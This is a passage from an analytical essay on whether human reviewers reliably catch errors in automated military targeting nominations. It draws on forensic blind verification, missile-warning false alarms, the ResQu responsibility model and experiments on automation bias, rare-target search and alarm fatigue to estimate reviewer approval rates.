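In blind verification, the second examiner does not know what the first one concluded. The Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), reports that every identification that rests on a single print now gets a blind verification as well as an ordinary one. A supervisor picks a verifier from another team, who receives unmarked photographs instead of the search screen. Blind verifiers also receive prints that the first examiner excluded or found inconclusive, because a verifier who received only matches would know the answer in advance. The blind verifiers whom the office interviewed said they could not guess the first examiner's conclusion.

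The FBI also re-examined 174 earlier identifications, each based on a single print and a database search. Blind verification confirmed all of them. If at least 2 percent had been wrong, and blind examiners could recognise the mistakes, they would probably have found at least one. But there may have been no errors to find, so the result is weak evidence of how well blind examiners catch them.

Better evidence that blinding changes behaviour comes from firearms examination, where examiners judge whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridges. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, cite a study of European casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner was blind. If informed examiners disagreed in 2 percent of cases, for example, blind ones would disagree in about 9 percent. The gap was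 wider when the first examiner had the higher status. Nobody knew the true answers in these cases, so some of the extra disagreements may have been mistakes by the blind examiners.

Scurich and Albright consider verification worse than useless when the verifier knows the first examiner's conclusion, because it falsely suggests that two people reached that conclusion independently. That seems too strong as a general rule, since such a verifier can still notice an obvious slip. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, nobody had published complete research comparing the benefits and drawbacks of blind and open verification of fingerprints. The case for blinding rests on a plausible mechanism and on the finding that blind verifiers disagree with the first examiner more often, but it lacks a direct measurement of how many errors blinding prevents.

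### A second kind of sensor

Missile warning avoids some of these problems by comparing sensors that work on different physical principles. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, while ground radars detect radio waves reflected from the missile once it has risen above the horizon. A glint of sunlight may cause a satellite to register a false launch, but it produces no radar echo.

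On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning. The four later reports did not independently confirm the first, because they came from the same system under the same conditions.

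Soviet radar had not detected any missiles, but at first that meant little, since missiles launched so recently would still have been below its horizon. Petrov relied partly on his expectation that a first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. In later interviews he said he had thought the odds were about even. His reasoning did not depend on how bright the signal was, so whatever caused the satellite's false alarm could not mislead him in the same way. However, the same reasoning might also have led him to dismiss a small real attack.

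A targeting reviewer can use a different method from the software's, for instance by asking why a military truck would stop at the same farm every morning. A reviewer who only compares the vehicle's outline with a picture of a military truck is repeating the software's work. Reviewers who learned to recognise targets from the software's training images may have learned to rely on the same misleading cues. A display that highlights the features behind a high score could have a similar effect by drawing the reviewer's attention to them.

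Two sensors are also less independent than they look if both send their data through the same computer. In November 1979, a training scenario entered the live computers of the US missile-warning command, and the computers displayed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations and learned that none had detected a launch. If they had looked only at the combined display, having multiple sensors would not have helped them.

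Petrov's case gives no error rate for either sensor, but a hypothetical rate shows how much the second can help. If each sensor wrongly reports an attack in 1 percent of ambiguous events, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one event in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.05, both will be wrong in about one in 1,700, which is still a large improvement on one sensor. The drawback is that waiting for the second sensor can take up much of a missile's flight, which lasts about half an hour.

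### Influence on the decision

Another approach is to measure how much of the final decision comes from the person. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University designed *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* to do this. The model starts from signal detection, with the person and the software each acting as a detector that takes one measurement of an object. Measurements of targets form a bell curve, and measurements of non-targets form another of the same width but with a lower average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the detector's sensitivity. If a detector classifies everything above the midpoint between the averages as a target, it gets 31 percent of objects wrong at a sensitivity of 1 and 13 percent at a sensitivity of 2.3.

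The software classifies the object first, and the person then treats that classification as evidence. A "target" classification lowers the measurement needed to justify an attack, and a "non-target" classification raises it. The model assumes that the person makes this adjustment perfectly and knows how reliable the software is.

The last step uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Let *Y* be the software's classification and *X* the person's decision to attack or not. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the decision before anyone knows the classification:

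*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

*H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the classification is known. The person's share of influence is the ratio of the two:

share = *H*(*X*|*Y*)/*H*(*X*)

The person's share in the decision is 0 percent if the software's classification settles it and 100 percent if the classification has no bearing on it. The share falls below 20 percent when the software is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. With software three times as sensitive, the share can rise from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent if the person weighs the costs very differently from the designers.

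These results rest on the generous assumption that the two measurements are uncorrelated for any given kind of object. Douer and Meyer suggest that this could hold if one were optical and the other electromagnetic. A reviewer who looks at the same image the software used has less to add, so even an ideal reviewer's share would presumably be smaller.

A reviewer can also have influence without being good at catching errors. In the loose setting, if reviewers can act only on nominations (the original model also lets them attack objects that the software classified as non-targets), one who approves 95 percent of correct nominations and 10 percent of false ones has a share of 24 percent. One who tosses a coin over each nomination has a share of 25 percent, but approves about 50 attacks on non-targets instead of 10, and only about half as many on real targets. The shares are almost equal because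 the ratio includes every decision that the classification does not predict, whether right or wrong.

An excellent reviewer may also refuse only a small share of nominations. If the software makes 96 nominations and one is false, a reviewer who refuses only that one catches every mistake while refusing about 1 percent of the nominations.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on people who sorted items into intact and faulty with a system's help. Participants with a sensitivity of 1 should have had a 12 percent share when the system's sensitivity was 2.3. They took 46 percent, and their combined sensitivity was only 2.0, so they would have done better by copying the system. Participants who were as sensitive as the system raised the combined figure to 2.6, but ideal use of both sources would have given 3.0.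 A force should therefore measure *h* and the true-approval rate directly to find out whether its reviewers are a safeguard.

### Forcing a separate judgment

The FBI now requires examiners to record their analysis of a latent print before they see a known print. If they notice a feature later, they mark it on a second photograph, which leaves the original record intact. A targeting reviewer could likewise record a verdict before seeing the software's. In cases where the truth later became known, the force could also use these records to measure how often the reviewer's unaided errors coincided with the software's, a correlation it needs to know.

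A review is hard to make independent because something has to direct the reviewer to the object. If reviewers see only objects the software has nominated, they know its answer even when the screen shows no box or score. This matters most when the software is usually right. At the strict setting, eight in nine nominations are correct, so a reviewer soon learns to expect a target, whereas at the loose setting only about half are correct.

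A force could help hide the software's answer from reviewers by mixing in objects that the software had passed over. Adding one such object for each of the loose setting's 194 nominations would double the reviewing time, to between 58 and 97 minutes at the pace of the earlier labelling experiment. The loose setting would then break even at a burden per review of about a fortieth of the value of a correct engagement, half the earlier figure. Adding one object for every ten nominations would take only three to five more minutes, but would do less to hide the software's answer.

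After the Mayfield error, an FBI team similarly proposed putting decoy prints in the packages for blind verifiers. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, staff found realistic decoys difficult and time-consuming to make, so the laboratory concentrated blind verification on the riskiest cases instead. Decoys should be easier to find in targeting, since the software examines thousands of real objects that it does not nominate. The most useful would be those that scored just below the threshold. Some of these would be real targets, so reviewing them might also catch a few that the software missed.

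The right remedy depends on why reviewers approve mistakes. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish people who follow a machine without looking at contrary evidence from people who see the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Making reviewers open the original image might help the first group, but would do little for the second. The paper proposes adding friction to the decision with two tools, reflection machines that prompt users to reconsider their choices and defeaters, or reasons to doubt a recommendation.

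Ten seconds of such prompts on each of 194 nominations would add 32 minutes, while showing them only before an approval would add about 17. The shorter option would add a step to approvals but not to refusals, so it could reduce correct approvals along with false ones, and a trial would have to measure both. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite research in which people over-relied more on systems that recommended a specific action than on systems that only supported their analysis. Leaving the recommendation off the screen would take no extra time.

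The content of a prompt also affects how independent the review is. If the software generates its objections from the same blurred image, it may miss the same things again. A record of where the truck went during the past week would give the reviewer new evidence, if the software had not already used it.

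## Experiments on whether people refuse wrong targeting advice

A force that hasn't measured *h* on its own reviewers and software has to estimate it from other evidence. The closest evidence comes from a few recent experiments in which people separate enemies from civilians, or hostile aircraft from friendly ones, with advice that is sometimes wrong. Some researchers found automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice against the available evidence, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Others found algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. The same reviewer can show both, because automation bias raises *h* and algorithm aversion lowers *t*. Each weakens the case for a looser threshold.

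### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found the most deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. On each of 12 flights, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The task therefore tested memory rather than the ability to recognise an enemy by sight.

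After the participant answered, a robot gave its own opinion. It disagreed half the time, regardless of whether the participant was right. The participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had said beforehand that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were the participant's. Participants did not learn during the task which answers were right.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time and the online group 67.3 percent, while almost nobody changed their answer when it agreed. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1 percent on their first answers to 53.8 percent on their final answers after the robot disagreed. The online group's fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. The robot's humanlike manner explained little of this, since a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box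 still persuaded people in 65.1 percent of disagreements.

A reversal rate leaves out the cases in which a reviewer approves a machine's mistake after already making the same mistake, so it differs from *h*. For the students, the published figures allow a rough estimate of both kinds of approval. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed, they gave up 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed. When the cases in which the robot confirmed their first answer are included, their final answer matched the robot's about 66 percent of the time when the robot was wrong and 91 percent when it was right. Without advice, the students were wrong 28 percent of the time.

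If those two figures stand for *h* and *t*, *h*/*t* is 0.72. The loose setting in the earlier example needs a ratio below about 0.17, even if a mistaken engagement is only as bad as a correct one is good. (The online group's figures don't allow the same estimate. They would imply that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, and Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite.)

The 66 percent figure is probably too high for false nominations, because it averages cases where the robot called allies enemies with cases where it called enemies allies. Participants resisted changing from "ally" to "enemy" more than the reverse, and a reviewer who gives in to a false nomination makes that change. In the paper's statistical models, the odds of reversing a decision about force were roughly twice as high when the first answer had been "enemy" as when it had been "ally".

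The participants also couldn't check the symbol again, because it had gone from the screen. Those who reversed their decision had initially been less confident (49 on a scale of 0 to 100) than those who kept it (66). In the online experiment, people rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. People who can't look again and believe their partner is better at the task have good reason to defer. The participants were wrong to think the robot competent, but they had no information about its record that could have corrected them. Reviewers who know their software's measured error rate on similar images would be better able to judge whether to defer.

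### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an adversary's by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. An adviser then gave an opinion, and the respondent could change their answer.

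The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was called an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. One of the nine conditions had no advice.

Respondents changed their answers in 23 percent of the trials with advice. This figure is not directly comparable with the much higher rates for Holbrook's robot because it includes trials in which the adviser agreed with the respondent. Right and wrong advice were equally likely, so the adviser should have disagreed about half the time. If almost nobody abandoned an answer the adviser had just confirmed, respondents switched in up to 46 percent of disagreements.

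People who did better in practice were less likely to switch their answers after an algorithm's advice. Those with a perfect practice score switched 18 percent of the time, and those who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time. Switching was most common among people with a moderate background in AI, whose predicted rate was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

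Respondents also switched slightly more often when the adviser was said to be extensively tested, even though it was wrong just as often as the other adviser. A force that vouches for its software should expect reviewers to approve more of the software's nominations, both right and wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn did not report separately how often people followed wrong advice, so their survey does not directly estimate *h*. A follow-up with military cadets comes closer to doing so.

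### What the cadets' error rate measures

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer against a guide, and only those with advice from an algorithm.

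| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched to wrong advice, among wrong-advice trials only (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages are too low for the argument about thresholds. The trial counts match the number of easy rounds in which groups of this size would have received an algorithm's advice, right or wrong. In about half of those trials the advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow, and dividing by all the trials roughly halves the rate. The modelled figures come from a regression that uses only wrong-advice trials and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians.

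Even the modelled rates leave out some approved mistakes, because they count only people who switched to the wrong answer after receiving the advice. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft and then got the same wrong answer from the algorithm had no reason to switch, so that trial does not count as automation bias, although in targeting it would be a false nomination that the reviewer approved.

The cadets got 23 percent of the practice aircraft wrong. If their error rate was the same in the easy rounds, *h* would be about 31 percent, with 23 points from cadets who were already wrong and 8 from cadets who gave way to the wrong advice. The same calculation gives about 66 percent for the civilians, but most of that reflects their difficulty with the task, since they got 48 percent of the practice aircraft wrong.

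The aversion figure, by contrast, probably overstates how often cadets refused right advice. It counts 229 trials in which they did not switch to the right advice. If the advice was right in about 258 trials, they "rejected" it 89 percent of the time, which is hard to believe of people who could do the task fairly well. In most of the 229 trials, they had presumably already given the right answer. Their practice accuracy suggests that this happened in about 199. In the other 30 or so, they refused a correction they needed, which is about half of the roughly 59 trials in which the algorithm could have corrected them. Their *t* would then be about 88 percent.

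Whether a force should loosen the threshold can depend on which figures it uses. With *h* at 8.3 percent and *t* at the 95 percent assumed earlier, *h*/*t* is 0.09, and the loose setting is worthwhile if a mistaken engagement does no more harm than a correct one does good. With *h* at 31 percent and *t* at 88 percent, the ratio is 0.35 and the loose setting is not worthwhile. Quoting the 3.9 percent as the reviewers' failure rate could understate it about eightfold.

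Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, though they say they can't prove it. The two groups also differ in other ways. The civilians answered in 2022 and came from nine countries, and 43 percent of them were men, compared with 72 percent of the cadets. The cadets were volunteers from a single course who received a little course credit. The cadets' better practice scores don't seem to explain the gap, since it remained after the researchers adjusted for the scores.

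The cadets did respond more than the civilians to the description of the adviser. They switched in 8.5 percent of trials when it was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians' rates barely differed. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were true. In this experiment, however, the description did not indicate how often the adviser was right. Reviewers who trust such descriptions depend heavily on whoever certifies the software.

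### Israeli personnel and the source of the intelligence

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky recruited people closer to the job of targeting for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with a close copy of a real targeting system's interface. Participants assess intelligence about a target from either AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

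*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. The difference was especially large when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, although he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

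This is good evidence against the idea that military personnel automatically trust a computer more than a colleague. It is much weaker evidence about *h*, because willingness to approve strikes is different from skill at refusing the wrong ones. Suppose reviewers approved 95 percent of the officers' correct nominations and 50 percent of their false ones, but only 80 percent of the software's correct nominations and 42 percent of its false ones. They would be averse to the software, but their *h*/*t* would be 0.53 for both sources, so the aversion would not justify a looser threshold.

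The effect of fuller information is ambiguous for the same reason. The abstract says the added explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, and they may well have helped people recognise sound recommendations. But if approvals of the software's nominations rose, *h* could have risen along with *t*. To separate the two, an experiment needs to include some wrong recommendations and record how often people approve them.

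Caution about collateral damage may protect bystanders, but it does less for a person whom the software has misidentified. If the software mistakes a farmer alone in his truck on an empty road for a combatant, he counts as the target, so the collateral damage estimate could be zero. The reviewer would then have none of the warning signs that made the Israeli participants hesitate.

Participants in an experiment also know that nobody will die, and they don't have a queue of targets to review, unlike the reviewers in Gaza whose checks reportedly took seconds.

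### Labels on a gunner's screen

An Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, tested something closer to the boxes that recognition software draws on live video. Each of 81 trainee officers acted as the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on foot. In video clips of about 20 seconds, a person approached the soldiers and produced either a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or a phone). The trainees clicked to shoot or let the clip run. Some clips had no labels, some had correct ones and some had wrong ones. The labels appeared with the scene, so the trainees did not record their own judgment first.

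The labels made no statistically significant difference. In clear footage, the trainees decided correctly 78.6 percent of the time with correct labels and 75.9 percent with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the task had been too easy, so they blurred and darkened the footage for a second group. They again found no significant effect, but that group had only 27 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

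*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same experiments by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, suggests that the trainees relied on their own eyes partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. Many trainees also said they stopped trusting the labels after they noticed the first error.

Wrong labels did not mislead the trainees, but the trainees made many mistakes of their own. The longer paper describes them as hesitant to shoot, yet its model estimates suggest the opposite. In one set of clear clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 percent when the person in military clothing held a rifle and 32 percent when the same person held an unusually shaped camera. By that estimate, about two-thirds of trainees would shoot the person with the camera.

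The paper's other figures support this reading. In clear footage, 96.1 percent of decisions to hold fire were correct, but only 68.9 percent of decisions to shoot were. Half the clips called for shooting, and 77.6 percent of all decisions were correct. These figures imply that the trainees shot 94 percent of the people who posed a threat and 42 percent of those who did not. In blurred footage, the corresponding shares were about 90 and 53 percent.

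If the labels had no influence, those last figures are also rough estimates of *t* and *h*. In that case, the trainees judged independently of the software's advice but would still have approved about half of its mistakes. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also report that the trainees were overwhelmingly confident even when they were wrong, and more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear footage. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which approvals need a second look.

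### Why the results differ

The table gives rough estimates based on the published figures. Those for the students and cadets average the results for wrong advice in both directions.

| Participants | Answered before advice? | What they could check | *h* | *t* | *h*/*t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Holbrook and colleagues) | Yes | Nothing, the symbol had gone | 66% | 91% | 0.72 |
| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Yes | Aircraft features, against a guide | 31% | 88% | 0.35 |
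| Australian trainees, clear footage (Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) | No | The person on screen | 42% | 94% | 0.45 |
| Australian trainees, blurred footage | No | The person on screen, less clearly | 53% | 90% | 0.59 |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers measured different things. Holbrook and colleagues counted reversals after a disagreement, Kahn and colleagues counted switches among a larger set of trials, and the Israeli team compared approval of advice from software with approval of advice from people. Someone could defer to a robot in most disagreements and still trust an intelligence officer more.

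The chance to check the advice probably explains much of the remaining difference between the studies. People deferred most when the evidence had disappeared. They deferred less when they could compare an aircraft with a guide, and the Australian researchers detected no deference when the person was still on the screen. A warning that the machine could be wrong can't explain this pattern alone, because Holbrook's robot gave one too. The Australian trainees could catch a wrong label and adjust their trust, whereas Holbrook's participants could not discover that the robot was guessing. But the groups also differed in training, nationality and task, and nobody has varied the available evidence while holding the rest constant.

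High stakes seem to make people more reluctant to approve an attack. Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants were then more willing to spare a supposed enemy on the robot's advice than to condemn a supposed ally. The Israeli participants were most wary of software when more bystanders would be at risk. Both findings suggest that *h* for nominations may be lower than the general rate at which people accept bad advice. However, the Australian trainees readily shot people who held cameras, which is a reason not to rely on this. Their briefing made them responsible for protecting colleagues, which may have made a failure to shoot feel like the worse error.

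All these estimates could be too low for real software. The robot, the aircraft adviser and the Australian labels were wrong by chance or by design, as often on easy images as on confusing ones, whereas real software may err mostly on objects that also confuse people. If software also mistook the oddly shaped camera for a rifle, the Australian figures suggest that reviewers would approve that false nomination about 68 percent of the time in clear footage and 80 percent in blurred footage, compared with 42 and 53 percent for harmless objects in general.

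The advice was also wrong about half the time in these three tasks, which is close to the loose setting in the earlier example but far from the strict one. Reviewers may watch less carefully when errors are rare, so the results may not apply to a more accurate machine.

### Answering before the advice arrives

Holbrook and colleagues propose making people deliberate before they receive a recommendation, or giving the recommendation only on request. Their participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, though, as had the people in both aircraft experiments. Answering first keeps the initial judgment independent, but it doesn't stop people from abandoning that judgment afterwards.

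These participants also started from a more neutral position than most targeting reviewers. They judged every image, with friends and enemies mixed together, whereas a reviewer who sees only nominations already knows the software's answer. A reviewer who never makes an unaided judgment may therefore follow wrong advice more often than these participants did, although the Australian result shows that people who see the advice from the start don't always follow it.

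A force that records first answers could make them binding, so that a weapon fires only if the software nominates an object and the reviewer independently calls it a target. For Holbrook's students, this rule would cut *h* from 66 to 28 percent and *t* from 91 to 72 percent, lowering *h*/*t* from 0.72 to 0.39. For the cadets, *h* would fall from 31 to 23 percent and *t* from 88 to 77 percent, lowering the ratio only from 0.35 to 0.30. The rule helps most where people are quick to defer, but it also blocks every correct nomination that the reviewer misjudges at first.

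Neither group would reach the 0.17 that the loose setting requires, because their unaided judgment was not good enough. Better training or clearer images might get them there. None of these teams compared people who answered before seeing the advice with people who saw it first, so the effect of the order is still unknown. A force could measure it by splitting its trainees into two such groups and showing both the same images, including ones the software actually got wrong.

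## How more false alarms change the reviewer

The argument for a looser threshold assumes that the reviewer will refuse 90 percent of false nominations at both the strict and the loose setting. But in the earlier example, loosening the threshold raises the number of nominations from 90 to 194, and the number of wrong ones from 10 to 99. Reviewers may catch a larger share of mistakes once mistakes are common, but they may also stop trusting the software or run out of time.

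### When mistakes are rare

People often miss things they seldom see. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, much like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

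Experience doesn't remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found that expert readers of mammograms missed 30 percent of cancers during clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12 percent of the same cancers in a set where it was common. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no significant difference between professionals and novices. Rarity made people demand more evidence before they reported a target, but did not consistently change how well they could tell targets from other things. This shift was large on average, but selective publication may have exaggerated it, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts.

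False nominations are rare for a targeting reviewer. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) ran the closest laboratory equivalent, a baggage search in which 98 percent of the bags contained a target (*Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*). People became more likely to report a target in a bag that had none. A reviewer who mostly sees correct nominations might likewise approve a wrong one.

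Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of a very accurate machine's mistakes, but they would probably still approve fewer mistakes overall. If reviewers missed false nominations at the same rates as Wolfe's participants missed tools, they would approve 3.5 mistakes per 100 nominations when 50 were wrong, 1.6 when 10 were wrong and 0.3 when one was wrong.

At the strict and loose settings, 11 and 51 percent of nominations are wrong, which is close to two of Wolfe's conditions. Suppose that *h* is 16 percent at the strict setting and 7 percent at the loose one. A reviewer who demands less evidence of a mistake also refuses more correct nominations, so *t* must fall too. If the reviewer tells wrong nominations from correct ones as well as in the original example, *t* is about 97 percent at the strict setting and 93 percent at the loose one.

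| Reviewer | Threshold | *h* | *t* | Correct engagements | Mistaken engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed error rates | Strict | 10% | 95% | 76 | 1 |
| Fixed error rates | Loose | 10% | 95% | 90 | 10 |
| Rates shift with rarity | Strict | 16% | 97% | 78 | 1.6 |
| Rates shift with rarity | Loose | 7% | 93% | 88 | 7 |

Loosening the threshold now adds about 10 correct engagements and 5 mistaken ones, instead of 14 and 9. It is worthwhile if a mistaken engagement is less than 1.9 times as bad as a correct one is good, compared with 1.6 before. On these assumptions, the effect of rarity slightly strengthens the case for a looser threshold.

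The effect may be weaker in targeting, however, because reviewers often never learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments where people learned after every trial whether their answer was correct. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without such feedback. There the effect reversed, and people put more doubtful items into a category as it became rarer. A reviewer who behaved like that would be quicker to suspect a mistake at the strict setting than at the loose one. Part of the usual effect comes from people giving up a search too soon, which matters less when the software has already drawn a box around the object.

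False nominations can be common overall while a particular kind remains very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Reviewers who refuse dozens of tractors a day may become very good at spotting tractors and still approve the one school bus that the software mistakes for a troop carrier. Lowering the threshold would help them catch the bus only if it led the software to nominate many more buses.

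Attention may also drift when little happens. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026) compared searches in which 10 or 50 percent of trials contained a target. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If mind wandering is also the main cause of misses in targeting, shorter shifts might help more than a different threshold.

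### When mistakes are common

Frequent false alarms can also make people dismiss alerts without looking at them. *Deciding with the machine*, a 2026 nursing commentary, describes a nurse who has seen dozens of false sepsis alerts over several weeks and clicks the next one away by reflex.

A reviewer who has merely become more suspicious still examines each nomination and so refuses mistakes much more often than correct nominations, whereas one who has stopped looking, like that nurse, refuses both at the same rate. Suppose that at the loose setting a reviewer dismisses 16 percent of nominations unseen and reviews the rest as carefully as before. Then *t* falls from 95 to 80 percent and *h* from 10 to 8.4 percent, and the force attacks 76 targets and 8 non-targets. With the strict threshold and a trusting reviewer, it would have attacked the same 76 targets and only one non-target. Dismissing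 a moderate share of nominations unseen can therefore cancel the looser threshold's whole gain in targets while leaving most of the extra mistakes.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured how people respond to an alarm that is often wrong. Students used a joystick to track a drifting target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for signs of a system failure. Some had no help with the gauge, while others heard a spoken alert. For one group, the alert sounded at all 40 failures and on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure, so about 44 percent of its alerts were false, close to the share at the loose setting. The researchers had told the participants which kind of error to expect.

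The group agreed with 93 percent of the true alerts, compared with 96 percent in a group whose alarm was always right. If *t* fell by the same three percentage points in the targeting example, the force would lose about 3 of the 14 extra targets. Participants also took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alerts instead of 0.41, apparently because they checked the gauge first. A delay that short would matter little to a reviewer with several minutes per nomination.

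More worryingly, the students agreed with 35 percent of the false alerts, although they knew that the alarm sounded too often. That makes *h*/*t* 0.38, well above the loose setting's limit of about 0.17. They were also worse at detecting failures than the students who had no alarm. The unaided group's sensitivity of 3.03 suggests that its members reported a non-existent failure about 6 percent of the time, if they favoured neither answer. The false alerts seem to have misled people on trials that most would have judged correctly alone.

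The experiment cannot show whether distrust lowered *h*, because no other group heard false alerts. It was also small, with eight people in each group, and the joystick task competed for their attention throughout. (The frequent false alerts harmed that task too, even while the alarm was silent.)

Air traffic controllers coped much better with a similar share of false alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 real-world warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these, 45 percent were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 percent across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. A conference paper on nearly the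 same data, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, adds that aircraft did not come too close to each other more often at those centres.

The controllers were watching the traffic themselves and had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They could compare an alert with a judgment they had already made, and a false one gave them little reason to change that judgment. Many targeting reviewers cannot make this comparison, because they see an object only after the software has nominated it. They also have less reason to resist the habit of dismissing alerts, because ignoring a correct nomination usually just leaves a target in place, while a controller who ignores a true alert may be responsible for a collision.

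The study therefore shows that frequent false alarms need not cause distrust, but this applies mainly to reviewers who follow the scene themselves. A drone operator who has watched a road all morning is in a similar position to the controllers. An analyst who opens a list of 194 nominations from places they have never seen is closer to the students, and has even less information if they have to ask another unit for footage to check a nomination.

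### Less time for each nomination

Ten reviewer-hours allow 6.7 minutes for each of the strict setting's 90 nominations, or 3.1 minutes for each of the loose setting's 194. Either is ample for a glance at an image, since people in the labelling experiment described earlier needed only 9 to 15 seconds per object. The difference matters when a reviewer wants to do more, such as watch earlier footage of the truck or ask whether another sensor detected it.

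Suppose a full check takes five minutes and a quick look takes one. At the strict setting, reviewers can fully check all 90 nominations with two and a half hours to spare. At the loose setting, they have time for about 101 full checks and 93 quick looks. If they approve 10 percent of false nominations after a full check and 30 percent after a quick look, and choose at random which nominations to check fully, *h* rises to about 20 percent. The force then attacks 19 non-targets instead of 10. With *t* still at 95 percent, *h*/*t* is 0.21, which again exceeds the 0.17 limit, so the loose setting is no longer worthwhile.

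Reviewers could do better by looking briefly at every case and fully checking only the doubtful ones. This works only if the software's mistakes look doubtful, and they might not. The Australian trainees who shot people holding cameras were usually confident that they were right.

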